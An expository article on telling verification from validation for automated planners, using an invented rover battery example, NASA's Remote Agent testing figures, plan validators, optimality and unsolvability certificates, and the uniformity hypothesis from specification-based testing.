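# Where testing an autonomous planner ends and validating its model begins

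## Planners, their models and the two questions asked of them

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planner takes a goal and descriptions of the current situation and the available actions, then searches for a sequence of actions that would achieve the goal. *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) notes that planners are already used in space missions, logistics and search and rescue. A failure in those settings can be catastrophic.

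*Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system* (Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, 2010) describes checking tools built around a planner for the European Space Agency's Mars Express orbiter. It also reports that even engineers and scientists struggle to confirm such models and plans by simple inspection. Planners therefore need more organised checking, which raises two questions. Does the planner do what its model and written requirements specify? Is the model good enough for the world in which the plans will run? These correspond roughly to what software engineers call verification and validation.

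### The parts of a planning system

The planning engine is the program that searches for a plan. *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Nau, 2025), a set of lecture slides for a textbook of the same name, summarizes its method as prediction plus search. Given a state of the world and an action, the engine predicts the next state, and it looks through many such predicted sequences for one that reaches the goal. Developers usually write an engine to serve many applications, so its code contains nothing specific to rovers or delivery trucks.

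A planner's domain model formally describes the available actions, the conditions under which each is allowed and the changes each brings about. A problem instance adds one starting state and one set of goals. This split goes back to an early design decision in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott released in 1998 and which became the field's common notation. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2011), which extended the language to handle time and numbers, explains that one domain description can be paired with many problem descriptions to give many different planning problems. *Issues in Planning Domain Model Engineering* (McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati, 2016) says the domain model holds whatever is "invariant over every planning problem", such as the types of object, the relations between them and the actions.

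Shrinah and Eder treat a planning problem as a triple (D, s₀, g), where D is the domain model, s₀ the starting state and g the goal. A plan is a sequence of actions ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩. If γ(s, a) is the state that D predicts when action a happens in state s, the plan generates a chain of states, with sᵢ = γ(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ). The plan solves the problem if D allows each action in the state where it comes up and g holds in the last state, sₙ. Fox and Long likewise define a valid plan as one that is executable and whose final state satisfies the goal. Every state after s₀ is a prediction, so a plan can be valid without anyone having observed the world since the starting state.

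The last part is the executive, the program that carries out a plan and reacts when a step fails. NASA's Remote Agent, which controlled the Deep Space One probe for a time in May 1999, had a separate executive. Pecheur's *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* describes a planner and scheduler that produced sequences of tasks from a model of the spacecraft's resources, an executive that received the plan and commanded the spacecraft systems, and a third component that diagnosed faults by comparing the spacecraft's observed state with the predicted one. The engine and the executive need different knowledge. Nau distinguishes descriptive models, which predict what an action will do, from operational models, which describe how to do it. For example, a drive across a field of sand may be a single jump from one place to another in the engine's model, but the executive has to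 carry it out as a long series of steering commands and sensor readings.

### A rover and its battery

A small invented example illustrates these parts. A rover at point A must reach point B, take an image there and transmit it. Taking the image uses 10 units of battery charge and transmitting it uses 15. Two routes lead from A to B, one over sand and one over rock. In the domain model, the sand route uses 30 units and the rock route uses 35. The sand route actually uses 45, and everything else in the model is correct.

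The rover can recharge only at A, and recharging fills the battery to 100. The engine returns the plan that uses the fewest units. Recharging adds nothing to that total, and when plans tie, the engine picks the one with fewer steps, so it includes a recharge only where the model makes one necessary.

In PDDL, the drive over sand looks like this:

```
(:action drive-sand
  :parameters (?r - rover)
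  :precondition (and (at ?r A)
                     (>= (battery ?r) 30))
  :effect (and (not (at ?r A))
               (at ?r B)
               (decrease (battery ?r) 30)
               (increase (energy-used) 30)))
```

The precondition allows the action only when the rover is at A and has at least 30 units of energy. The effect is that the rover is no longer at A but at B, its battery has lost 30 units and a running total of energy used has gone up by 30. A problem instance can then set minimising that total as the objective. Fox and Long use the same device in an example with a car and a truck, where driving from Paris to Berlin uses 40 units of fuel and the objective is to minimise total fuel use. They put the fuel figures in the problem file, whereas the 30 here is part of the action itself. McCluskey and colleagues allow for both practices, noting that the problem file may also hold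 invariant information. An energy or fuel figure that stays the same in every instance belongs to the domain model, whichever file it is in.

Suppose a problem instance gives the rover 60 units at the start. By the model, the sand route costs 30 + 10 + 15 = 55 units in all and the rock route 35 + 10 + 15 = 60. Either is affordable, sand is cheaper, and the engine returns a three-step plan:

| Step | Charge left according to the model | Charge left in fact |
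|---|---|---|
| start | 60 | 60 |
| drive-sand | 30 | 15 |
| take-image | 20 | 5 |
| transmit | 5 | impossible: 15 units needed, 5 left |

The rover ends up at B with an image it cannot send. On the rock route, it would have finished the job using exactly the 60 units available.

The rover fails to get its image home only if it starts with 55 to 69 units of charge. The sand plan needs 70 units, but only 55 according to the model. A rover that starts with 70 or more has enough to complete the plan. One that starts with fewer than 55 also succeeds, because under the model it can't finish without recharging, and a full battery leaves it 30 units to spare.

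### Building the thing right, building the right thing

The usual way to tell verification from validation comes from the software engineer Barry Boehm. In *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984), he attached a question to each term. As the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* words them, the question for validation is "am I building the right product?" and the question for verification is "am I building the product right?"

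The current engineering standard, IEEE 1012-2024 (IEEE, 2025), makes the same distinction. Verification and validation are meant to determine whether the products of a development activity conform to the requirements of that activity, and whether the finished product satisfies its intended use and its users' needs. The first corresponds to Boehm's "building the product right", and the second to his "right product".

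Easterbrook (2010), in *The difference between Verification and Validation*, reproduces an explanation drafted in the 1990s for NASA's software verification facility, in which validation checks whether the specification captures the customer's needs and verification checks whether the software meets the specification. On this account, verification is fairly objective if the documents are precise enough, while validation requires judgement about how well a system addresses a real need.

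People who build simulations use "validation" in a slightly different sense, to mean checking a model against the world. ASME's *VVUQ Intro Module Part 3 Validation* (2025), teaching material from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, describes it as comparing a model with real-world observations, and gives the example of a city that builds unnecessary roads because its traffic model is inaccurate. Software standards have included this sense too. DOE's *Validation*, a definition that the US Department of Energy takes from the 2004 edition of IEEE 1012, includes evidence that software "correctly models physical laws" and rests on proper assumptions about the system. Official usage is not entirely consistent either, since the same definition also mentions satisfying specified requirements, which most authors would call verification.

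Verification means checking an artefact against a written reference, such as code against a model or a model against requirements. Validation means checking an artefact against the need it serves or the world it describes, and planners require both of these checks. Pecheur warns that the distinction between verification and validation depends on what counts as the requirements and the specification, and it is disputed whether the two can be cleanly separated at all. The rover, at least, is a clear first case. Its three-step plan passes verification because under the model it is allowed, reaches the goal and is optimal, but validation shows that the rover does not send its image.

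### One model in two roles

The number 30 in the drive action has two roles. For the engine, it is part of a specification. Pecheur compares the model to a high-level program that the engine "executes" in a somewhat unusual way, and suggests that application developers should trust the engine as a C programmer trusts the compiler. An engine that used 45 instead of 30 for the sand route would be faulty, even though 45 matches the terrain, because its job is to plan with the model it has.

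For anyone who cares about the rover, the same number is a claim about sand. PDDL's design encourages this reading. McDermott's maxim for the language was "physics, not advice", which Fox and Long take to mean that a model should express the physical properties of the world and leave out hints about how to search. They concede that every model simplifies and that none is purely physics. Even so, the number is a statement about the physical world, and it is false.

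Most specifications, unlike a planner's model, don't describe anything in the world, so they can't be false. A specification for a sorting program might demand ascending order when the customer wanted descending, which would make it the wrong specification but not a false description. With a planner, a programmer corrects the engine if its arithmetic departs from the model, and a modeller corrects the model if it departs from the battery readings. The 30 is the standard in the check on the engine and the figure being tested in the check on the terrain.

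McCluskey and colleagues define the domain model as a formal specification of the part of a requirements document that describes the application domain. By that definition, the model has to match the requirements as well as the actual domain. It can fail to reflect what somebody wrote down, or should have written down, about what the planner is for and what its plans must respect.

### Five relations and a defect in each

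Planning researchers have divided up the checking in several ways. In *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems* (2005), edited by Fox, Goldberg and colleagues, Marcel Becker and Douglas Smith use two headings for Planware, a tool that generates scheduling programs from models. Under "model validity" they ask whether the model expresses its designers' intentions and whether it captures the physical process. Under "implementation correctness" they ask whether the generated program behaves as the model prescribes. Cesta and colleagues list separate checks for the domain model, the plan, the planner and the execution. A model can match its designers' intentions and still misdescribe the world, so it helps to classify checks by what they compare. That gives five relations: engine against model, model against requirements, requirements against need,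 model against world, and execution against plan.

Verification means checking the engine against the model, and it is fairly easy for a single plan. A separate program steps through the plan, tests each precondition, applies each effect and checks the final state. Fox and Long call this "plan validation", although it compares the plan with the model and not with the world. The 2002 planning competition produced about 5,000 plans, too many to check by hand. Showing that the engine will work correctly on every possible instance is much harder.

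Suppose the rover's engine wrongly stops at the first plan it finds. Starting with 60 units, it returns the rock route, which uses all 60 according to its model, although the sand route would use 55. A step-by-step check passes this plan because it is valid, so only a comparison with the plan that uses the fewest units exposes the fault. Whether it counts as a fault depends on what the engine's developers promised. Many planners in the 2002 competition ignored plan quality while searching and measured it afterwards, which Fox and Long regard as pragmatic, though it sometimes leads to poor plans. The faulty rover would succeed by luck, because the rock route really uses only 35 units, but the engine is still wrong by the only reference that applies to it. An engine can also fail by returning no plan, since, as Pecheur notes, many engines search by rules of thumb that may miss a plan that exists.

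A different reference for checking the model is the requirements, the written statements of what plans must or must not do. Suppose the mission rules forbid any plan that takes the battery below 10 units. The rover's model contains no such limit and allows transmission whenever 15 units remain, so from a start of 60 it permits a plan that ends with 5, even according to the model's figures. An analyst could find this defect by comparing the two documents, without measuring anything. For Mars Express, Cesta and colleagues translated the planner's model into a form that automatic tools could search, to check, for instance, whether a transmission to Earth always follows a science activity. They call this domain validation, while Shrinah and Eder call it domain model verification. Verification is the better name because the reference is a written statement.

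A requirement can itself be wrong. Suppose the rover's heaters need 20 units to keep the electronics working overnight, but whoever wrote the rule about 10 units did not know this. The modeller adds the 10-unit limit, every plan the engine produces satisfies it, and one night the electronics fail. Comparing the documents would not have caught the error, because they agree. Checking requirements against need is validation in Boehm's original sense, and here it takes someone who knows how cold the rover gets. Easterbrook argues against leaving validation to the start and end of a project, partly because needs change as new software makes new things possible and people then want them.

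The sand cost is the standing example of a defect between model and world. To find it, somebody has to drive over the sand, or something very like it, and read the battery meter. Reading the model, or comparing it with a requirement about reserves, would not reveal the error. Cesta and colleagues describe the outcome of such errors as plans that are correct with respect to the model but useless in the real world. Shrinah and Eder distinguish three possible results of a faulty model. The planner may find no plan, an unrealistic plan that fails when carried out, or an unsafe plan. The rover's plan is unrealistic. If the modeller had instead set battery use too high, at 80 units for each route, the total would have been 105, more than a full battery holds, and the engine would have reported that the task was impossible.

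Fox and colleagues state in the preface to their workshop volume that, in experience up to then, most errors in planning systems were in the domain models. But a difference between model and world need not be an error. In a rover model by Fox and Long, all the energy needed for a drive is deducted from the battery when the drive starts. A real battery drains gradually, but they deliberately modelled it this way so that no other activity could use energy the drive would need later. Whether a model is adequate for a given use depends on what it has to get right for that use, and how accurately.

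The last relation is between execution and the plan. Checking it is also verification, because the plan is a written reference, but now the executive is under test. Suppose the camera times out and the executive records the step as complete. It moves on to transmit, and the rover uses 15 units sending an empty file, even though the engine, the model and the requirements may all be correct. Pecheur traces the halt in Remote Agent's 1999 flight to a defect in its executive, where two threads, under rare timing, ended up waiting for each other.

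A correct executive does not guarantee a successful plan either. Cesta and colleagues point out that a valid plan can be brittle, because disturbances arise that nobody could have modelled in advance. The sand plan failed even without a disturbance. The executive did everything in the right order, driving the planned route and taking the image, but reached the transmit step with only 5 units in the battery.

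## What a set of passed tests shows about a planner

When NASA's Remote Agent took control of Deep Space One in May 1999, its planner ran on board. Nobody on the ground approved its plans before the executive carried them out, so the project needed evidence in advance that the plans would be sound. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes how the team gathered that evidence and gives figures for the test cases, the working time and the bugs.

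The team distinguishes two ways a planner can fail. The planner can run out of time before finding a plan, which they call a failure to converge, or it can return a wrong plan. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so there will always be inputs for which a plan exists but the planner can't find it in time. The team aimed for convergence on all of the most likely inputs and a high proportion of the rest.

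Their argument for correctness was that if the domain model implies the requirements and the engine enforces the model, every plan will meet the requirements. Ideally they would have proved that the model implies the requirements, but they thought this problem was almost certainly undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure could settle every case. So they ran the planner on sample inputs and examined the resulting plans.

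### Choosing a few hundred cases

The planner's inputs included the goals, the plan's start time, the spacecraft's state and the time it needed for each turn. The team described these inputs with 20 parameters. Some had only two values, such as whether the camera was healthy, and others could be any whole number. For the large ranges, a test engineer who knew the domain model picked values that looked like important boundaries, or simply a high, a middle and a low value. Turn duration, for example, got six values between 30 and 1,200 seconds.

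Smith and colleagues put the number of possible inputs in the billions. To get down to a manageable number they used all-pairs selection, in which every value of each parameter occurs together with every value of every other parameter in at least one case. Here is how it works for three of the parameters, with two values each:

| Case | Camera switch | Camera healthy | Spacecraft pointing at |
|---|---|---|---|
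| 1 | off | yes | Earth |
| 2 | off | no | asteroid |
| 3 | ready | yes | asteroid |
| 4 | ready | no | Earth |

There are eight possible combinations, but these four contain every pair of values, so they will trigger any bug that depends on one or two of the values. They will miss a bug that appears only when the switch is off, the camera is healthy and the spacecraft points at an asteroid. The reduction in cases is much larger with more parameters. For k parameters with v values each, the number of cases grows in proportion to (v/2) log₂ k, so doubling the number of parameters adds only a fixed number.

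All-pairs cases differ from a normal input in many respects, which made it hard to work out why one had failed. The team therefore added an all-values set. They started from a baseline input known to produce a valid plan and changed one parameter at a time until every chosen value had been tested. If one of these cases failed, the changed parameter was the likely cause. The set takes 1 + Σ(vᵢ − 1) cases, where vᵢ is the number of values chosen for parameter i.

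After excluding impossible combinations, the team had 126 all-pairs cases and 119 all-values cases, and it added 22 more to exercise the planner's interfaces with other software. That makes 267, but Smith and colleagues report 289. The difference is 22, so they may have counted the interface cases twice. NASA's validation report, *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), gives 269 planner tests, which the team repeated for each of six software releases. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusions.

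Testing one release took 5.6 work-weeks, but running the cases and the automatic checks took only about half a day of that. Updating and debugging the cases and tools took 3.0 weeks, mostly because the model, the goals and the file formats kept changing. Reviewing the output took 1.5 weeks, and filing and closing bug reports took the remaining week. Human labour therefore limited the number of cases, and faster computers would hardly have helped.

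To save labour, the team also tested only variations on two sets of goals that it expected to use in flight, one lasting 12 hours and one lasting six days. In March 1999 the mission's managers imposed new constraints, and the team had to replace the six-day scenario with a two-day one. The shorter schedule had no slack between activities, so the planning engine had to abandon partial plans and try again more often. It began to run out of time on kinds of inputs that the tests had not included.

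### What the tests found and missed

Smith and colleagues sorted the planner's bugs into four classes and recorded how each had come to light:

| Class of bug | Found by all-values | Added by all-pairs | Found in other ways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 20 | 12 | 1 | 33 |
| Correctness | 37 | 5 | 9 | 51 |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 | 52 |
| Engine | 22 | 5 | 30 | 57 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 | 193 |

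The two selected sets found 74 of the 84 convergence and correctness bugs, or 88%. They found only 55 of the 109 interface and engine bugs, about half. Engine bugs were the largest class, and more than half of them turned up in other ways, often by accident during development. These are shares of the bugs eventually found, and nobody knows how many remained.

The result for the engine is probably weak because, as Bernard and colleagues say, the team chose its tests to exercise the domain models and tested the engines only along the way. Of 233 problem reports about the planner, Bernard and colleagues attribute about 45% to the model and less than 10% to the engine, whereas engine bugs make up 30% of Smith and colleagues' table. The figures for the model agree if the convergence and correctness bugs, which are 44% of the table, count as faults in the model. The engine figures may differ because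 Bernard and colleagues put some of what Smith and colleagues counted as engine bugs in a broad "other" category, which covers such things as file formats.

The all-pairs cases found 25 bugs beyond the 104 that the all-values cases had found, and nearly half of the 25 were failures to converge. Smith and colleagues suggest that such failures often arise when several constraints interact, so changing one value is less likely to trigger them. Testing pairs was not always enough, because one bug depended on three quantities together: the time the ion drive needed to start, the time until the next session of navigation images, and the length of the turn towards the first asteroid. The team found that bug by luck while integrating the software.

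They suspected that going from pairs to triples would bring diminishing returns, but they had no way of knowing. They lacked a coverage criterion for planners, a rule saying which kinds of case a set of tests must include. Such a rule might require the tests to exercise every constraint in the domain model, or every way two goals can compete for power. Without one, they had "no objective measure of the delivered reliability", even after a flight in which the planner showed no faults. Other projects have the same gap. Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz (2022), in *Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, reviewed 195 studies and found that many had no rigorous measure of how effective or adequate their methods were.

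### Deciding whether a plan is right

A tester also needs a procedure for deciding whether a test passed, called an oracle. Good oracles are hard to find for many programs, which is known as the oracle problem. A planner may have thousands of acceptable answers to a single input, so comparing its output with one correct answer won't work. The Remote Agent team could check convergence with a clock, but to check correctness it needed something to compare each plan with, and the obvious candidate was the domain model.

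Feather and Smith (1999) describe the checker they built in *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles*. It loaded a finished plan into a database and translated each of the planner's 200 or so timing constraints into a query. For example, one constraint required every idle period of the ion drive to end exactly when a period of thrust began, and the query looked for idle periods that didn't. Checking a typical plan took about two minutes. The checker could be far simpler than the planner because it only had to examine a plan, not search for one.

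This kind of check can expose a faulty engine but not a faulty model, because its constraints come from the domain model. Smith and colleagues write that "there is little point in validating the model against itself," so they wrote a second specification, a small set of requirements in formal logic, and asked spacecraft experts to review an English version. In the rover example, an oracle derived from the model passes the sand plan, while one that includes the mission rule about keeping 10 units in reserve rejects it. Neither oracle can detect the error in the number of units the model assigns to the sand route.

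A second specification helps only to the extent that it is independent of the first. In Feather and Smith's example, the planner's language was sometimes too narrow to express a simple rule, so the modellers had to break the rule up into several constraints. The database language could express the whole rule, so Smith wrote the original as a single query and ran it on the plans. This query could reveal a mistake in how the modellers had broken up the rule, while the translated constraints would have repeated the mistake.

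Oracles have bugs too. Feather and Smith found that the hardest ones to notice were those that let bad plans through, and they planted errors in good plans to see whether the checker would catch them. They also had it report separately when a plan satisfied a constraint trivially. For example, a plan with no thrust obeys every rule about periods of thrust, but gives no evidence that the planner handles those rules correctly. When the checker reported many anomalies in a plan during development, Feather assumed that he had misunderstood the planner's language. This was sensible, since real errors in plans were rare, but an oracle loses some of its independence when its author corrects it until it agrees with the planner.

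If the engine finds no plan within the time limit, it may be slow or faulty, or no plan may exist, and telling these apart can be as hard as planning itself. Confirming that a plan is optimal is just as hard. Metamorphic testing partly avoids these problems by running the program on two related inputs and checking whether the outputs are related as they should be. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a sine function, for which sin(π − x) must equal sin x, whatever that value is.

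For the rover, one such relation is that starting with more charge can't make the most efficient plan use more. Suppose the faulty engine, which stops at the first plan it finds, tries rock before sand and considers recharging last. Starting with 60 units, it returns the rock plan, which uses all 60. Starting with 59, it can't reach the rock without recharging, so it returns the sand plan, which uses 55. Because the plan used more charge when the rover started with more, the tester can tell that the engine is faulty without knowing the right answer in either case. An engine that always chose rock would still pass this test, since the charge its plan used would never change.

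### What 289 passes are worth

Suppose that the oracle is perfect and that all 289 cases pass. Suppose also that the planner fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use, and that the testers drew their cases independently and at random from those inputs. The chance of 289 passes in a row is then (1 − p)²⁸⁹. Setting this equal to 5% gives the usual upper bound:

(1 − p)²⁸⁹ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/289) ≈ 0.0103

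If a planner passes all 267 test cases, its failure rate is at most 1.1% with 95% confidence. A planner that failed more often would have less than one chance in 20 of passing them all. For n passes the bound is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. The Remote Agent team managed about ten cases per working day, so 3,000 would have taken about 300 working days.

The bound also allows quite serious faults. A planner that fails on 0.5% of inputs will pass 289 random tests about 23% of the time. That failure rate is realistic, because a separate analysis late in the project found that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of plan start times.

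But the Remote Agent tests don't support even the 1% bound, because the formula applies only to cases drawn at random from real use. The all-values cases cluster around the baseline, and the all-pairs cases combine hand-picked values without regard to how often they occur together. Choosing cases this way may well be better for finding bugs than drawing the same number at random.

Boundary cases may be harder than ordinary ones, in which case the true failure rate is probably lower than the bound, but only if the boundaries are in the right place. Bernard and colleagues report that the tests were designed on the assumption that turns took at most 20 minutes, while actual turns could take over an hour. The longest turns stressed the planner in a way that no selected case had.

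A set of passed tests also applies only to the version of the software that was tested. From January 1999 a board of senior project members had to approve every change, and it rejected 18 of the 66 requests it received, including six of the last ten. Each bug fix would have produced a program that had not been through the tests, so the board often preferred to leave a known bug in place and arrange the flight to avoid triggering it.

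More test cases would not have solved every problem. The rover has so few inputs that a tester could try them all, using each whole number from 0 to 100 as the starting charge. Testing every input would leave no sampling error, and a correct engine would pass all 101 tests against the model. The rover would still fail to send its image in the 15 cases where it starts with 55 to 69 units, because the tests compare the plans with a model that is wrong about sand.

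Even with a correct model, a planner can take too long to find a plan. A test shows how long the search took on one input, but a small change to that input can send the search into a long series of dead ends. According to Bernard and colleagues, many new planner problems were discovered in the last four months of the project, after formal testing had ended. In the vast majority, the planner was working correctly but couldn't find a plan in time. In flight, the planner found its first plan, but it searched noticeably longer than it had on the ground. The team later discovered that the spacecraft's file of target asteroids differed from the one used in the ground test, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem.

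### Checking every plan

For wrong plans, at least, an alternative to sampling the engine's behaviour is to have a separate program check each plan before the executive gets it. The checker can stop a wrong plan when it appears, so the engine's behaviour on untried inputs matters much less.

The best-known checker for PDDL is VAL, and current systems still use similar tools. *SCOPE* (2026), a system for planning in open-ended environments, has a validator that steps through the plan and also checks that every object mentioned exists and has the right type. If a check fails, the validator returns the number of the failing action, the missing conditions and the unmet goals, and the system uses this information to revise the plan and the model.

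The reliability of such a check depends on the kind of plan. Fox and Long explain that checking is straightforward for simple PDDL models, because a plan is finite and a program can simulate it to the end. Quantities that change continuously are harder to handle. King's College London, which distributes VAL, lists an option that lets the program assume a condition holds when it is too complex to verify. VAL also treats actions less than 0.01 time units apart as simultaneous, unless the user sets another tolerance. Several VAL releases fixed bugs, and the program comes with no warranty of reliability.

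*Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) mathematically defines the part of PDDL2.1 that deals with time. It then proves that its validator implements this definition, using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs. This removes most of the worry about bugs in the validator, but the definition may still differ from what the people who write models have in mind.

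Any validator would accept the rover's sand plan, because the plan is valid if the drive uses 30 units. Validators also can't replace a bad plan, so when they reject one, the system has no plan. For Deep Space One, that would have been better than a bad plan, because its executive kept the spacecraft in a safe idle state while it waited for a plan. A vehicle in traffic may have no safe state to wait in.

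### Proving that a plan is the cheapest, or that none exists

In *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025) point out that an optimal planner is meant to guarantee three things: its plans are correct, no better plan exists, and any problem it reports as unsolvable is unsolvable. A validator can check the first by following the plan. The other two depend on every possible plan, so the planner has to supply a proof.

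In this approach, the proof that no plan costs less than some bound B uses an invariant, a condition on the current state and the cost so far. The proof must show that the invariant holds at the start, when the cost is zero, that no action can make it false, and that it is false in any goal state reached at a cost below B. Therefore, no plan can reach the goal for less than B.

The same reasoning works for the rover. Let r(s) be the least energy the model says the rover must still spend from state s: 30 units if it is still at A, plus 10 if it has not taken the image, plus 15 if it has not transmitted it. If c is the energy used so far, the invariant is

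c + r(s) ≥ 55

At the start, c is 0 and r is 55. Driving over sand adds 30 to c and takes 30 off r, so c + r stays the same, while driving over rock adds 35 to c and takes only 30 off r. Taking the image moves 10 units from r to c, transmitting it moves 15, and recharging changes neither. Since c + r never falls and r is 0 at the goal, c must be at least 55 there. The sand plan ends with c at exactly 55, so no plan can do better. The faulty engine that returned the rock plan could not have produced a sound proof that 60 was the minimum.

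Checking such a proof requires trusting the rules of the proof system and the translation of the planning problem into it, but not the planning engine. Dold and colleagues show analytically that recording the proof slows A*, a standard search algorithm, by at most a constant factor, provided that generating proofs for the estimates that guide the search adds a similar overhead.

Proving that no plan exists is harder in practice. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, translate a planning problem into a network of simple machines with clocks. An unverified program searches the network and produces a certificate that the goal is unreachable, and a formally verified program checks the certificate. They also verified the translation in Isabelle/HOL, and the whole development is 43,000 lines long. Of 397 benchmark problems,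 the system proved 75 unsolvable and ran out of time or memory on nearly all the rest. The best unverified tool proved 146 unsolvable. Users still have to trust several other components, including the PDDL parser and the program that fills in actions with particular objects.

Such a certificate would also have confirmed a false answer about the rover if the modeller had entered 80 units for each route. The proof would correctly show that no plan exists in the model, but the rover could still have done the job.

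All these certificates concern one problem at a time. Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, prove something once for an entire domain. A* uses a heuristic, an estimate h(s) of the cost still to come from state s, and it returns a cheapest plan if the estimate is never too high. In LeanPlan, a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, writes a heuristic for each domain together with a proof of two properties:

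- h(s) = 0 in every goal state
- h(s) ≤ c(a) + h(s′) whenever action a, at cost c(a), leads from s to s′

The second property means that no action lowers the estimate by more than the action's cost. The rover's r(s) has both properties. The kernel of the Lean programming language, a small proof checker, checks the proof, which is about the same code that the planner runs. Unlike any number of tests on example problems, the proof covers every problem in the domain that meets certain stated assumptions, however large.

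LeanPlan checks the assumptions before each search and does not use the heuristic if they fail, which happened on three of 1,170 test problems. The checks also exposed a mistake in a competition's training problems, where a robot stood on a tile that the file listed as clear.

Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that users of their system have to trust Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime, the program that reads the PDDL files, and the formal definition of PDDL. The system doesn't certify that a problem is unsolvable, and it handles only models in which every action has unit cost, so it couldn't use the rover's energy figures. Its guarantees are about the model, and Pereira and colleagues warn that an inaccurate model can still produce plans that are unsafe in reality.

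The proofs also don't establish how long a search will take. LeanPlan solved 348 of the 1,170 test problems within five minutes each and left 822 unsolved. Scorpion, a leading planner without such proofs, solved 272. To find out which inputs the engine will fail to solve in time, developers still have to run it on a sample and judge how far the results apply to other inputs.

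## The uniformity hypothesis: from one passed test to a whole class

The Remote Agent team tested only six turn durations and assumed that the planner would treat the durations in between similarly. Testers make such assumptions whenever they run a program on fewer inputs than it will receive in use, and they usually leave them unstated. *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications* (Bernot, Gaudel and Marre, 1991) sets out a theory that pairs every set of tests with an explicit list of the assumptions that would make the tests sufficient.

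The theory covers programs that have a formal specification. It is a theory of verification because "correct" means only that the program agrees with its specification.

### Testing everything

Gaudel and Le Gall (2008), in *Testing Data Types Implementations from Algebraic Specifications*, explain the theory with a container that holds natural numbers, in no particular order and possibly with repeats. The empty container is [], and y::c is the container c with the number y added. The operation isin(x, c) reports whether x is in c, and remove(x, c) takes out one copy of x. The specification consists of six axioms, three for each operation. Those for isin are:

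1. isin(x, []) = false
2. if x = y, then isin(x, y::c) = true
3. if x ≠ y, then isin(x, y::c) = isin(x, c)

A test is an axiom with particular values in place of its variables. Replacing x with 0 in the first axiom gives the test isin(0, []) = false. The program computes both sides, and the tester checks that they agree.

The exhaustive test set contains every such instance of every axiom:

Exhaust = { σ(φ) : φ is an axiom and σ replaces its variables with values }

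There are infinitely many possible containers, unlike the rover's starting charges, so nobody can run this exhaustive test set. It still serves as a fixed reference point for the theory. A program satisfies an axiom if the axiom holds for all values, so a program that passed every test in the set would seem to be correct.

Even exhaustive testing requires an assumption about the program. The program's answers might depend on hidden internal state, so a test it passes once could fail later. It might also produce containers that cannot be built with the specification's operations, which the tests would never include. The minimal hypothesis, H_min, rules out both possibilities and assumes that the tester has a reliable way to compare results. For a program that satisfies H_min, passing the exhaustive test set is equivalent to being correct.

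### Testing contexts

Bernot and his co-authors call the combination (H, T, O) a testing context, where H is a set of hypotheses about the program, T is a set of tests and O is an oracle. A good context has two properties:

- It is valid if every program that satisfies H and passes T is correct.
- It is unbiased if every correct program that satisfies H passes T.

Choosing T from the exhaustive set avoids bias, because a correct program passes every test in that set. A test from outside the set may be biased. For example, remove(0, 0::0::[]) = [] would reject correct programs, because the specification says to remove only one zero.

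Oracles can be biased too. Bernot and colleagues describe a stack stored as an array and a height. Adding 3 to an empty stack and then removing it returns the height to 0 but leaves the 3 in the array. An oracle that compared the arrays would report a difference from a new stack, even though no stack operation can reveal the leftover 3.

An oracle can instead compare two stacks by their heights and then by reading and removing their top elements one at a time. But it can miss faults because it never adds an element, so two stacks it reports as equal may behave differently after the next addition. In a second version of the program, for example, reading the top returns the height instead of the top element if exactly one element has been added since the last removal. Relying on this oracle therefore requires another assumption in H.

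Testers reduce the exhaustive set to a usable one by refinement. A context (H₂, T₂, O₂) refines (H₁, T₁, O₁) if H₂ implies H₁, any program that satisfies H₂ and passes T₂ also passes T₁, and O₂ decides at least as many cases as O₁ without accepting anything O₁ rejects. Each step typically adds an assumption and drops the tests that the assumption makes unnecessary. Refinement preserves validity, so a tester who starts from H_min and the exhaustive set ends with a valid set.

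A tester who assumes only H_min tests everything, while one who assumes that the program is correct tests nothing. Bernot, in *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications*, calls the second approach the "lazy example" and notes that it can be reasonable if a trusted tool generated the program from its specification. Both extremes are valid and unbiased, so validity is a guarantee only if the hypotheses hold, and its value depends on how believable they are.

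### Uniformity and regularity

The uniformity hypothesis is the most important assumption between these extremes. For a program P, a formula φ and a class of values D, it states:

for any t₀ in D, if P satisfies φ(t₀), then P satisfies φ(t) for every t in D.

If the uniformity hypothesis holds for D, one passed test shows that the program passes everywhere in D. A correct program always satisfies the hypothesis, but a faulty one does so only if it passes everywhere in D or fails everywhere in D. The tester is therefore assuming that any fault affecting D will cause a failure at every point in D.

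The regularity hypothesis concerns size. If |t| measures the size of t and k is a chosen limit, it states:

if P satisfies φ(t) for every t with |t| ≤ k, then P satisfies φ(t) for every t.

Here the tester assumes that any fault will show up in some small case. This would be false for a program that stores each container of numbers in an array with 100 places and fails on the 101st number. Gaudel and Le Gall advise testers to use such hypotheses with care, and often to check the code for limits, such as array bounds, before choosing k, the largest size to test.

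Limiting a container to three numbers leaves only a few possible shapes, but infinitely many numbers could fill them. Bernot and colleagues therefore apply the regularity hypothesis to the data type under test and the uniformity hypothesis to the simpler values inside it.

### How axioms supply the classes

To use the uniformity hypothesis, a tester has to choose D, and can base the choice on the axioms' preconditions. The third isin axiom applies when x ≠ y, so its class contains all pairs of different numbers, together with any container c. Gaudel and Le Gall choose isin(1, 0::3::[]) = isin(1, 3::[]) as the test for this class. One test for each axiom makes six tests in all.

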